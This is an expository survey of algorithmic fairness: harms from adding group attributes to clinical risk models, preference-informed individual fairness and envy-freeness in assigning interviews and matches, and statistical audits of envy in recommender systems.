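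| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The overall error rate falls by a point, but the error rates for young men and older women rise. The increases are small in absolute terms, at about three more errors among the older women and one among the young men. These figures come from the training data, though the same pattern appeared in the test data.

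A second example, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. Suppose that 25 young men and 25 older women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 older men do not. A model that uses neither age nor sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A second model adds points for being young and points for being female. Young men and older women each get enough points for a positive result, which is correct. But young women get both sets of points, so the model wrongly marks all 24 as ill. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all the remaining errors are for young women, who previously had none.

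Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on six clinical datasets to find out how common the problem is. The standard approach, a simple model that adds points for each attribute, produced a statistically significant violation of rationality or envy-freeness for at least one group on four of the six. On five of the six, it produced violations in how well it ranked patients by risk, and also in how closely its predicted risks matched the actual rates. More flexible models and separate models for each group did not reliably prevent violations. In one intensive care dataset, separate models increased error by 10 per cent for patients over 30 with HIV.

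Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race cut the error rate by 1.4 points overall but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose race the records listed as "other". Men in the "other" category could have expected a more accurate prediction by reporting any other race. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a clinical model should include race only when there is evidence that it helps. Even then, race may stand in for social conditions that affect health, and treating it as a fixed cause can discourage people from improving those conditions.

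To test for such harm, a developer trains an extra model without the attributes and compares the two models' errors for each group on patients left out of training. To check envy-freeness, the developer also changes the group label in patients' records and sees whether the predictions improve. If the model without the attributes has lower error for a group, the hospital can use that model for that group.

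It is difficult to get enough patients to test reliably whether both groups gain accuracy. Cornelis and colleagues calculated that with 100 patients and one yes-or-no attribute, any statistical test for a gain of at least one percentage point in both groups will be wrong more than 40 per cent of the time in the worst case, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Larger datasets can have the same problem when the gains are small. Cornelis and colleagues used hospital records to predict whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days, and tested the models on 13,337 patients. Adding age and race seemed to help white patients but raised the error rate by 0.3 points for non-white patients over 45 and by 2.2 points for younger non-white patients. But the data could not reliably show whether every group gained at least 0.2 points. Larger effects are easier to confirm, so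 this limit is a poor reason to skip checks for serious harm.

### Letting patients decide what to disclose

Joren and colleagues propose *participatory systems*, which let patients decide whether to disclose an attribute such as HIV status and still give a prediction to those who withhold it. Patients who withhold all such attributes must get predictions at least as accurate, on average for their group, as those of a model trained without the attributes. Each further disclosure must make predictions more accurate for the group that makes it.

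One version requests attributes one at a time and displays the expected gain from each. In a system that predicts death in intensive care, patients over 30 who have reported HIV learn that also reporting their age would reduce error by an estimated 21.5 per cent. For younger patients with HIV, reporting age brings no gain, so the system does not request it. This reverses the burden of proof in Ustun and colleagues' procedure, because the system drops a question unless the data show that answering it helps.

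On all six clinical datasets that Joren and colleagues tested, systems that let patients choose whether to disclose group attributes made fewer errors overall than standard models. For sleep apnoea, a standard model that used age and sex had an error rate of 29.1 per cent. Letting patients choose between this model and one without those attributes reduced the rate only to 28.9 per cent, while adding more models for different groups reduced it to 24.1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the added models. On one heart dataset, a group still did significantly worse by disclosing its attributes.

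No patients made any choices in these tests. Joren and colleagues assumed that people would disclose an attribute whenever it improved predictions for their group, and left studies with real users to future work. Their theory does allow for people who mind disclosing. The utility of a choice r for person i is

u_i(r) = b_i(r) − c_i(r)

where b is the benefit of a more accurate prediction and c the personal cost of revealing the information. A patient who fears a leak of their HIV status can accept a higher risk of error to keep it private, even if most people with HIV would rather disclose it. This patient is a divergent individual, and a model that requires the attribute would ignore their preference.

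### What consent cannot tell a patient

Consent protects patients 4 and 5 much less. They would be told, correctly, that disclosing their group cuts the error rate from 30 to 20 per cent, but if they agreed on that basis, they would get a wrong diagnosis.

Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are "not an individual-level guarantee" and also suggest telling patients how much disclosure changes their own prediction. Patient 4 would then learn that the two models' predictions differ, but not which is correct. The group's own model is correct for three of the five patients whose predictions differ, so it would still be sensible for patient 4 to choose it.

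More data would not necessarily solve this. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the type of model, how tumours were measured, which hospital supplied the data and the sample of patients. On average, the models ranked patients about equally well whether they were trained on 400 patients or 10,000. But even with 10,000, the middle 95 per cent of a single patient's risk estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points in the most extreme case. If surgeons operated whenever the estimated risk reached 10 per cent, about 11 per cent of the models would lead to a different decision from the majority for a typical patient.

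A model's estimate for a patient is the rate of disease among people with the same recorded features. Every patient belongs to many such groups, and the estimate depends on which features the developer chooses. Barreñada and colleagues still think hospitals should use models that improve results overall, but that doctors should discuss the uncertainty with each patient instead of basing treatment on the model alone.

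A warning that a model is likely to be wrong about a patient would help that patient more than an average gain for their group. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to produce such warnings when some diagnoses in the training data are wrong. The method trains many models on plausible corrected versions of the records and uses them to estimate how likely a mistake is for each person. A doctor could then order another test for a patient at high risk of a mistake. The method addresses errors in the recorded diagnoses, but not every reason a model might misjudge someone.

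### Choosing models for groups, or groups for models

Two methods from 2025 are meant to improve the match between models and patients. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a specialized medical imaging model, or "expert", for each group. They then used a separate set of patients to decide whether each group should get its expert or the pooled model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

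For skin cancer, with patients grouped by age, the AUC of the worst-served group rose from 75.1 to 76.0 per cent and overall AUC rose from 84.1 to 84.6 per cent. A simpler version, in which the groups shared the same image features and only the final step differed, lowered the worst-served group's AUC to 73.7 per cent. Of the methods compared on skin, X-ray and glaucoma images, only the full method always matched or beat the pooled model on both measures. These figures are averages over three runs. In one glaucoma run, the method gave a group the pooled model, although the group's own expert model would have done better on the final test patients.

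A version designed to narrow gaps can also, by design, leave a group without the better model available for it. In another glaucoma run, both groups' expert models beat the pooled model, but the method gave the better-off group the pooled model. That reduced the gap in AUC from 0.95 points to 0.15 and lowered the better-off group's AUC from 83.1 to 82.0 per cent. This is harmless by the method's standard because nobody does worse than under the pooled model, but doctors have a duty to do their best for each patient.

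*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* changes the groups instead. One model learns to sort people by their recorded features while others learn to make predictions for the resulting groups. In the example of ten patients, a perfect sorter would send patients 1, 2 and 3 to the group's own model and patients 4 and 5 to the pooled one, and all ten would get a correct diagnosis. But this works only if something in their records distinguishes the first three patients from the other two.

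The paper states that its definition does not require every individual to prefer their assigned model, so it protects better-drawn groups but not each person in them. It also measures the share of people for whom no other available model would have done better. With two learned groups, that share ranged from 87 to 98 per cent across five datasets, none of them medical. On German credit records it was 91 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when the researchers grouped people by sex. On the American income data, grouping by race did slightly better than the learned groups.

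Even these shares overstate how many people the models served well. On the COMPAS records, about 34 per cent of people got a wrong prediction. For 13 per cent of all people, another available model would have been right. Every available model would have been wrong about the remaining 21 per cent, and the measure counts them as unharmed.

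## Assigning job interviews to candidates who want different employers

People who are equally good at a job may want to do it for different employers. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova, Rothblum and Yona use such a case to show that individual fairness and envy-freeness can each rule out a sensible decision, and they propose a condition weaker than both.

### Four candidates and three employers

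A university runs a careers fair for future software developers and gives each student at most one interview. It judges students by their grades in computer science. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 have equally good grades, and candidate 4 has much worse ones. The table shows how they rank employers X, Y and Z, with invented utilities of 3 for a first choice, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for no interview.

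| | X | Y | Z | No interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Candidate 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Candidate 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The natural assignment sends candidates 1, 2 and 3 to X, Y and Z, their first choices, and gives candidate 4 no interview.

Individual fairness forbids this, because it requires the distance D between two people's chances to be at most the distance d between their qualifications. D is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the differences between their chances of each outcome. It equals 1 when one person is certain to get X and another is certain to get Y. The first three candidates are at distance d = 0 from each other, so they must all have the same chance of each employer. The university could send all three to X or hold one lottery for all of them. Either way, their utilities would add up to 6 instead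 of 9, because each employer is worth 6 to the three together.

Envy-freeness allows the three first choices but not the refusal. If M(x) is person x's outcome, or chances of each outcome, it requires for every pair of people x and y

u_x(M(x)) ≥ u_x(M(y))

Candidate 4 has a utility of 0 and would get 3 from candidate 1's interview, so candidate 4 envies candidate 1. To remove this envy while candidate 1 keeps X, the university must give candidate 4 something just as good, whatever their grades. If each employer has only one slot, the only envy-free solution without a lottery is to hold no interviews.

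*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) uses the same name for a different condition, under which nobody would want to change groups before the decision. Candidate 4 would have a complaint only if being in another group would have led to a better result. This condition detects discrimination between groups without a measure of similarity, but it doesn't compare candidates 1, 2 and 3 with one another.

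### Comparing each person with a fair alternative

*Preference-informed individual fairness* allows different treatment of similar people when the person concerned prefers it. For every pair x and y, there must be some alternative p that x could have received such that

D(p, M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) and u_x(M(x)) ≥ u_x(p)

The first part means that p would have been individually fair to x compared with y, and the second means that x likes the actual outcome at least as much as p.

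The distance between candidates 1 and 2 is 0, so the only possible alternative for candidate 1 is Y. Candidate 1 prefers X, so the condition holds. The same reasoning applies to every other pair among the first three. If candidate 4 is at distance 1 from the others, any alternative is close enough, including no interview, so the university may refuse candidate 4. The next table compares this assignment with four others, assuming that employers can interview as many candidates as the university sends.

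| Outcomes for candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Individually fair | Envy-free | Preference-informed | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z, none | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| X, Y, Z, X | No | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| X, X, X, none | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| Z, X, Y, none | No | No | No | 3 |
| None for anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The new condition rejects only the fourth assignment, which treats equals differently and gives each of them their last choice.

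Candidate 4 gains some protection if their grades are only somewhat worse. At a distance of 0.4, any fair alternative to candidate 1's interview must include at least a 60 per cent chance of X. The worst such alternative, a 60 per cent chance of X and otherwise nothing, is worth 1.8 to candidate 4. The university can therefore no longer refuse candidate 4. An interview with Y, worth 2, would be enough, but one with Z, worth 1, would not.

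Every individually fair assignment satisfies the new condition, because x's actual outcome can serve as the alternative p. Every envy-free assignment also satisfies it, because y's outcome can serve as p. The new condition also allows some assignments that are neither individually fair nor envy-free, as the first row of the table shows.

Kim and colleagues also consider a simpler compromise, which tolerates envy up to the distance between two people:

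u_x(M(x)) ≥ u_x(M(y)) − d(x, y)

The simpler rule can be too permissive. Suppose two candidates are at distance 0.5, and each values their own favourite employer at 1 and the other's favourite at 0.5. The rule lets the university send each candidate to the other's favourite, even though both would gain by swapping. Preference-informed individual fairness forbids this because the unequal treatment benefits neither of them.

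### How much utility individual fairness can cost

Suppose a university assigns each of 300 equally qualified candidates an interview with one of three employers, and each employer is the favourite of 100 candidates. A candidate gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the others. Individual fairness requires that all the candidates have the same chance of getting each employer, so total utility is 100 whichever employer or lottery the university picks. Giving everyone their first choice produces 300. With 30 employers, each the favourite of ten candidates, the total is 10 under individual fairness and 300 when everyone gets their first choice.

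The ratio equals the number of outcomes. Kim and colleagues show that it cannot be larger if people value a lottery at its average utility, because the university can always give everyone the outcome with the highest total utility. If people may value lotteries in any way, the ratio can reach the number of people. However, the proof uses very odd preferences, in which each person wants one exact set of odds and gets no utility from any other.

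These are worst cases. For the first three candidates at the careers fair, the ratio is only 9/6, because a second choice is still worth something to them. But a few people can lose a lot even when the ratio is small, as the two in ten who want Y do when everyone gets X.

In online advertising, two people may be similar for one advert and different for another. For example, a parent and a non-parent may be equally qualified for a technology job, but the parent would rather see an advert for toys. Individual fairness, applied to each advert separately, still requires both to see the job advert equally often.

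Individual fairness can greatly reduce total utility even when the measure of similarity matches what people want. Suppose everyone in a population of 100 gets a utility of 1 from a general advert, and ten of them get 10 from a specialist advert that is worthless to the rest. Showing each person their favourite yields a total utility of 90 + 100 = 190. But all 100 people are similar with respect to the general advert, so individual fairness requires them all to see it with the same probability, a. The ten people who prefer the specialist advert can then see it with a probability of at most 1 − a, so total utility is at most 100a + 100(1 − a) = 100. With more adverts and ever smaller groups, the ratio of the unconstrained total to the fair total can get arbitrarily close to the number of adverts.

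### Permission without an obligation

Preference-informed individual fairness lets the university give people what they want but doesn't require it to. Suppose ten equally qualified candidates all want interviews at X and place no value on interviews at Y or Z. The university earns a fee of 0.6 for each interview at X. It earns 1 for sending any of the first five candidates to Y or any of the other five to Z, and nothing for other interviews. Under individual fairness, it would send everyone to X and earn 6. Under the preference-informed version, it can send the first five to Y and the other five to Z and earn 10. Since no one gets X, none of the candidates values their own interview or envies anyone else's.

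Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen under any condition that relaxes envy-freeness. They suggest requiring either total utility or each person's utility to be at least as high as under a chosen individually fair assignment. Requiring this for each person would protect divergent individuals better, since one person's gain could not make up for another's loss.

A company can also use lotteries to achieve envy-freeness while giving up little and without helping the customer much. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, a company wants to show one customer an advert worth 0 to her and show a second customer an advert that the first would value at, say, 0.1, so the first would envy the second. The company can fix this by showing the first customer her favourite advert, worth 1 to her, one time in ten. Her average utility rises to 0.1 and the envy disappears, although she still sees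 the worthless advert nine times out of ten.

Devic, Kempe and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, argue that the preference-informed condition is too weak even when the decision-maker loses nothing by giving people good outcomes. For example, two equally qualified candidates might compete for two jobs, each preferring a different one. Tossing a coin to decide who gets which job would give both candidates the job they wanted less half the time. It would still satisfy individual fairness, and therefore the preference-informed version, because both candidates have the same chance of getting each job.

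Devic and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from what each candidate would deserve if the university knew everyone's merit exactly. A less able candidate should get a job only if every more able candidate has something they prefer. In practice merit is uncertain, so they imagine drawing everyone's true merit many times and making the deserved assignment each time. A real lottery is fair if it gives each candidate at least the same chance as in these imagined draws of getting their first choice, one of their top two choices, and so on.

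In the coin-toss example, both candidates would get their first choice in every draw, so the university must always give it to them. If they both wanted X, and the first had a 70 per cent chance of being the more able candidate, the first would get X 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. This approach replaces the measure of similarity with an estimate of merit, which may be just as hard to justify. However, Devic and colleagues show that small errors in the entitlements cause only small losses of fairness.

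### Finding an assignment and applying it to new people

A computer can efficiently find the best preference-informed assignment under two definitions of preferring one lottery to another. Under the first, people prefer the lottery with the higher average utility. Under the second, called *stochastic dominance*, they prefer a lottery only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility. In both cases, Kim and colleagues can write the condition as linear inequalities whose number grows only polynomially with the number of people and outcomes. Standard methods can then minimize any convex objective, such as lost revenue.

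Stochastic dominance needs only a ranking from each person, but it leaves many lotteries impossible to compare. When candidate 4 was at distance 0.4, an interview with Y was enough because its utility of 2 exceeded 1.8. Under stochastic dominance, that interview isn't enough, because the alternative offers some chance of X and Y offers none.

The method does not cover people who value combinations of outcomes, such as a varied set of adverts. It also creates an alternative for every ordered pair of people, which means almost a million alternatives for 1,000 candidates. And it needs everyone's details in advance, whereas visitors to a website arrive one at a time.

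A company might instead survey a sample of people, find an envy-free assignment for them and extend it to everyone else. Balcan and colleagues proved that this can fail badly. In their proof, q features divide the population into 4^q types, and a coin toss decides which of two outcomes each type prefers. The company surveys half of the types and gives each its favourite, so nobody in the sample feels envy. But the company learns nothing about the other half. Any rule will give about half of those people the wrong outcome, and they will envy everyone who got the one they wanted. Almost certainly, at least one pair in 25 will involve substantial envy. With ten features, this can happen even after the company surveys 524,288 types.

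Envy-freeness carries over to new candidates much better if the company restricts itself to simple rules. Balcan and colleagues allow a random mixture of a few rules from a family with a low *Natarajan dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family is. A family can fit a set of people if we can choose two different outcomes for each person so that the family contains a rule for every way of giving each person one of their two. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest such set. For rules that give each person the outcome with the highest weighted score, the dimension is at most the number of features in the score.

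The required sample then grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, so doubling the number of features roughly doubles the sample. In the unrestricted case, doubling the features roughly squares the number of types to survey. The sample must also grow with the square of the number of rules in the mixture.

The guarantee is only approximate. At one setting, if a rule causes no envy in the sample, then with high probability at most 7 per cent of pairs in the population will have envy above 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That envy could be concentrated in seven people out of a hundred who envy almost everybody else. Because the guarantee limits envy across pairs rather than for each person, it can miss a badly served minority, just as a group average can.

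Simple models may also fit some people worse than others. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) warns that models with too little capacity may neglect users with less common preferences. A simple model is therefore most likely to miss envy among these users.

### Demographic parity for people who may not want the job

Kim and colleagues also adapt demographic parity to people's preferences. Suppose groups A and B have ten members each, and five members of A don't want an interview because they have already accepted a job. If all ten members of B get an interview, standard demographic parity requires the university to interview all ten members of A, including the five who don't want one.

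*Preference-informed statistical parity* allows the university to leave them out. An assignment passes if there is an alternative that

- gives every member of B the same result as before,
- satisfies demographic parity, and
- is no better for any member of A than what they actually got.

Interviewing all of B and the five willing members of A passes, because interviewing everyone instead would help nobody in A. Interviewing all of B but nobody in A fails, because interviewing everyone would help the five willing members.

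This group guarantee can leave the willing members without interviews, even though it appears to respect each member's wishes. Suppose the university interviews five members of B and nobody in A. An alternative that gives interviews to the five unwilling members of A satisfies parity, but it makes nobody in A better off, since the unwilling members prefer no interview and the willing ones get none in either case. The original assignment therefore passes, although five people in A wanted an interview and none got one.

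If parity requires k interviews in group A and r members don't want one, each of those r members uses up one of the group's places. The university then needs to interview only k − r of the willing members, or none if r is at least k.

In theory, ordinary demographic parity has the same gap, since the university could satisfy it by interviewing the five unwilling people. In practice they would decline, and the university would have to interview willing people to reach the required rate. The preference-informed version removes that pressure. It also loses the main practical advantage of demographic parity, which is that an auditor doesn't need to know what each member of A wants. A stricter rule could require equal interview rates among people who want an interview. Half of B got an interview, so two or three of the five willing members of A would get one too.

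### When employers have few slots

If two candidates with the same grades both want the only interview slot at employer X, preference-informed individual fairness requires a lottery. A coin toss can solve this simple case, but Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, show that lotteries can still produce unfair assignments when employers also rank candidates.

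The Gale-Shapley algorithm is a classic method for matching doctors with hospitals. Each doctor applies to their favourite hospital, which provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and a hospital may drop a doctor if one it prefers applies. The result is *stable*, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their current match.

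In their example, doctors 1 and 2 are equally qualified and doctor 3 is different. Each of the three hospitals has one place.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | A | B | C |
| Doctor 2 | A | C | B |
| Doctor 3 | C | A | B |

Hospital A prefers doctor 3 to doctors 1 and 2, hospital C prefers both of them to doctor 3, and every hospital tosses a coin to decide between doctors 1 and 2. If doctor 2 wins A's toss, doctor 2 gets A, doctor 1 gets B and doctor 3 gets C. If doctor 1 wins it, doctor 2 goes to C and displaces doctor 3, who then applies to A and displaces doctor 1. Doctor 1 ends up at B either way, while doctor 2 has a 50 per cent chance of A, even though every hospital treats the two doctors equally.

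Karni and colleagues fix this by letting doctors and hospitals exchange probabilities of a place instead of whole places. Hospital A must then accept doctors 1 and 2 together or reject both. Their algorithms produce matchings that are fair and stable up to a small error, but only if any two doctors are either interchangeable or completely different, and hospitals are indifferent between interchangeable ones. If either assumption fails, no algorithm in a broad class that includes theirs and Gale-Shapley can always produce a fair and stable result.

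Another approach is to ignore the envy of less qualified people. Jain, Jha and Solanki (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets*, study the assignment of teaching assistants to university courses. They count one assistant's envy of another only if the first has at least as high a grade in the other's course. By this standard, candidate 4's envy of candidate 1 would not count. But the smallest difference in grades is enough to dismiss a complaint, and if two people with equal grades want one place, the problem has no solution without a lottery. When each course needs a given number of assistants and a minimum average quality, finding a solution is NP-hard even for two courses, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case.

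Lotteries designed to equalize chances can also make some applicants worse off without helping anyone else. *Fair-by-design matching* (2018) gives an example with four applicants, three of whom cannot all be satisfied at once. A lottery can give all four a two-thirds chance of a suitable place, but the fourth could always have one without displacing anyone. The paper therefore uses a max-min objective, which gives every individual the strongest possible guarantee and would not reduce the fourth applicant's chance just to make it equal to the others'.

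### False reports and adapted preferences

All these methods need to know what candidates want, and candidates may gain by lying about it. Suppose two candidates have equal grades, and the second has a 50 per cent chance of an interview with employer X and otherwise gets no interview. The first values an interview with X at 1 and one with employer Y at 0.5, while the second cares only about X. The university wants to send people to Y, and it can send the first candidate there for certain, since they value this as much as a 50 per cent chance of X. But if the first candidate claims that Y is worthless to them, the university must offer them a 50 per cent chance of X as well. If it still sends them to Y the rest of the time, their true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

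Kim and colleagues assume that the university knows everyone's preferences, and Devic and colleagues take the reported rankings as given. Companies can also infer preferences from behaviour, and Balcan and colleagues suggest using the rate at which people click on adverts. They argue that utilities are easier to learn than a measure of similarity. But people can only click on adverts they have seen. Kim and colleagues warn that a system may also estimate a minority's preferences less accurately, which would introduce a new bias.

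An institution may also use supposed preferences to excuse unequal results. In the 1970s the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Co. employed few women in its well-paid commission sales jobs. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued, Sears argued that women were less interested in these jobs. Historians of women's work testified for both sides. A federal judge ruled for Sears in 1986, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988).

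Sears's argument concerned women as a group. Preference-informed individual fairness would require evidence about each woman, so a woman who wanted commission sales could not lose her claim because other women did not want it. Preference-informed statistical parity would protect her less, because every woman who did not want the job would reduce the number of women the company had to accept.

Asking each woman which employer she prefers would still not settle whether past exclusion had shaped her answer. Philosophers call preferences *adaptive* when people form them in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can expect less. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) describes this as an unconscious process. Suppose candidate 2 ranks X last because X has rarely hired women and she long ago stopped thinking of it as a place for her. The university sends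 her to Y, her first choice, and she envies nobody. This assignment satisfies preference-informed individual fairness, although individual fairness would have required the university to give her the same chance of an interview with X as candidate 1.

Kim and colleagues accept that fairness may sometimes require going against people's preferences, but their framework doesn't cover such cases. They add that the available outcomes may themselves be biased, for instance if they mainly suit the majority, and that letting people choose among biased outcomes helps only a little.

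It is hard to know which preferences to discount. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that the philosopher Jon Elster argued that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but that few writers would ignore them altogether. Khader (2009) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that a lack of autonomy is a poor test for adaptive preferences, and that identifying them requires a theory of what is good for people. The university would then have to judge whether X is better for candidate 2 than she believes. It could easily be wrong, since she may rank X last only because of the commute.

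The university can avoid part of this problem by asking candidates which interview they would take if they could have any, instead of where they expect to succeed. It could also offer candidate 2 the same chance of X as candidate 1 and let her exchange it for Y. A woman who left X off her list only because she expected a rejection could then take the interview, while one who no longer wanted to work there would still choose Y.

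## Testing whether users would prefer another user's recommendations

A music service cannot ask every listener to rank every possible playlist. It only has data on how people react to the songs it has already chosen for them. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes measuring envy by experiment. An auditor sometimes shows a user the recommendations another user would have received and records whether the first user likes them better.

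### Why equal satisfaction is a poor target

Suppose one listener enjoys 90 per cent of the songs on their best possible list, while another, whose mood varies, enjoys only 50 per cent of the songs on theirs. The service can make them equally satisfied only by giving the first listener worse songs. If the first listener would enjoy 60 per cent of the second listener's songs, equalising satisfaction also creates envy, because the first listener would prefer those songs to their own.

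Do and colleagues found both effects in simulations based on about 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm and 2,000 users of the film site MovieLens. Pushing users towards equal satisfaction lowered total utility by 10 per cent for music and 5 per cent for films, compared with giving everyone their best recommendations. It also left 61 per cent of the music listeners and 13 per cent of the film viewers preferring someone else's recommendations by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

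Envy-freeness never penalizes a service for giving people their best list. Let π_m be user m's recommendation policy, the rule that sets how likely each item is in each situation, and let u_m be m's utility. With a tolerance of ε, the condition for every pair of users m and n is

u_m(π_n) ≤ u_m(π_m) + ε

If π_m is the best possible policy for m, m cannot do better with another user's policy. This argument assumes that any number of people can receive the same item, which is true of songs but not of jobs or dates. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that when both sides have to choose each other, maximizing total welfare does not guarantee envy-freeness.

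Rules meant to help artists can also create envy. Suppose a service must divide each user's recommendations between rock and jazz in proportion to how much the user likes the songs in each genre.

| | Rock song 1 | Rock song 2 | Jazz song 1 | Jazz song 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for user 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Utility for user 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

User 1's utilities add up to 1 for rock and 1.5 for jazz, so jazz gets 60 per cent of the recommendations. If the service always picks the user's favourite song in each genre, user 1 has an average utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. User 2 gets the same two songs in the opposite proportions, which would be worth 0.92 to user 1. User 1 therefore envies user 2, and user 2 envies user 1 for the same reason. Giving everybody the same genre shares would avoid this problem.

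### The algorithm

The test treats one user at a time as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find out which slot machines pay best by playing them. The user's own policy is the baseline, and the policies of other users are the alternatives. Each recommendation earns a reward between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the user likes a song. The algorithm, called OCEF (Online Certification of Envy-Freeness), keeps a confidence interval for the average reward of every policy and repeats these steps:

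1. Pick one of the remaining alternatives, for example at random.
2. Show the user a recommendation from it, unless the baseline's interval is wider than the narrowest interval among the alternatives or the user risks losing too much reward. In either case, show one of the user's own recommendations instead.
3. Record the reward and update the intervals.
4. Drop every alternative whose upper bound is no higher than the baseline's lower bound plus ε.
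5. Return "envy" if an alternative's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound, or "no envy" if no alternatives remain. Otherwise start again.

The limit on losses requires that the user's expected reward, averaged over the test so far, never fall below 1 − α times what their own recommendations would have earned. If a user likes half of their own recommendations and α is 0.1, the average must stay at 45 per cent or more. An alternative that the user likes 20 per cent of the time could then make up at most one recommendation in six, if all the others were the user's own. Since the auditor does not know the true rates, the algorithm uses the lowest plausible rates for the alternatives and the highest plausible rate for the user's own policy, given the data.

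Do and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the verdict is correct and the user's losses stay within the limit throughout. A verdict of "envy" means that some alternative is truly better, even if only slightly, while "no envy" means only that none of the alternatives tested is better by more than ε. A user with a small amount of envy may therefore get either verdict. This overlap is deliberate, because a test that had to decide whether an alternative was better by more or less than ε might never end.

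### One user and three alternatives

Suppose a listener likes 50 per cent of their own recommendations, 20 per cent of user A's, 45 per cent of user B's and 70 per cent of user C's. Let ε and δ both be 0.05, and leave out the limit on losses for now. With three alternatives and the settings Do and colleagues used, the margin of error after n recommendations from a policy is

√(3.96 × ln(129 × ln(1.99n)) / n)

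After 900 recommendations from each policy, the margin is about 17 percentage points.

| Policy | Observed rate | Confidence interval | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 50% | 33–67% | Baseline |
| A's | 20% | 3–37% | Dropped |
| B's | 45% | 28–62% | Still in the test |
| C's | 70% | 53–87% | Still in the test |

The algorithm drops A because 37 is less than 33 + 5. C looks better than the baseline, but their intervals still overlap. If the rates stay the same, the margin falls just below 10 points after 2,800 recommendations from each remaining policy. C's lower bound then rises above the baseline's upper bound at about 60 per cent, and the algorithm reports "envy".

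By then the listener has received 9,300 recommendations, or three months' worth at 100 songs a day. Compared with their own recommendations, A's gave them about 270 fewer songs they liked and B's 140 fewer, but C's gave them 560 more. The test therefore left them with about 150 more songs they liked.

Showing that there is no envy takes much longer. If the listener also liked only 45 per cent of C's songs, the algorithm would need about 11,400 recommendations from each of the three remaining policies, or 35,100 in all including A's. At 100 a day, that would take almost a year. Do and colleagues assume that tastes and policies stay fixed during the audit, which they consider reasonable if significant changes take weeks, but the assumption is much less reasonable over a year.

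### Testing a sample of users

Comparing every user with every other would take far too long on a large service, so Do and colleagues relax the requirement in two ways. They ignore a user's envy if it concerns no more than a share γ of other users' policies, and they allow a share λ of users to have more envy than this. An audit then needs to test only

ln(3/δ)/λ users, each against ln(3M/δ)/ln(1/(1 − γ)) alternatives,

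where M is the number of users tested and both results are rounded up. If λ and γ are 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the auditor tests 41 users against 75 alternatives each, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. This works because if more than 10 per cent of users were envious, a random sample of 41 would miss all of them less than 1.4 per cent of the time.

A service with a million users can pass even if 100,000 of them have serious envy and each of the others would prefer up to 100,000 other users' policies to their own. This is a weak guarantee for people with rare tastes. Suppose only 1 per cent of users share someone's taste, and they all get excellent recommendations while this person does not. Even if the auditor tests this person, there is a 47 per cent chance that the 75 alternatives will include none of the good policies. Lowering both λ and γ to 0.01 would help, but the audit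 would then need 410 users and 1,006 alternatives for each.

The audit stops as soon as it finds one envious user, so a failed audit does not show how common envy is. A service that fails may still satisfy the relaxed criterion, which allows some users to be envious.

### Duration and cost in the experiments

Do and colleagues tested the audit on the Last.fm and MovieLens data with 41 users and 75 alternatives. They simulated users' responses instead of recruiting real users. A model filled in the missing preferences, and they treated its estimates as the truth and drew likes from them. For each dataset, they audited one system with envy and one without. The system without envy made choices closer to random, so its users received more similar recommendations.

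When there was no envy, users lost some reward during the audit, and they lost more when the limit on losses was looser. When there was envy, users gained reward, as in the example with user C. In tests on MovieLens, the audit was quickest with a moderate limit. A moderate limit makes the algorithm show more of the user's own recommendations, which improves every comparison by narrowing the baseline's interval. If the limit is too strict, the auditor learns too slowly about the alternatives.

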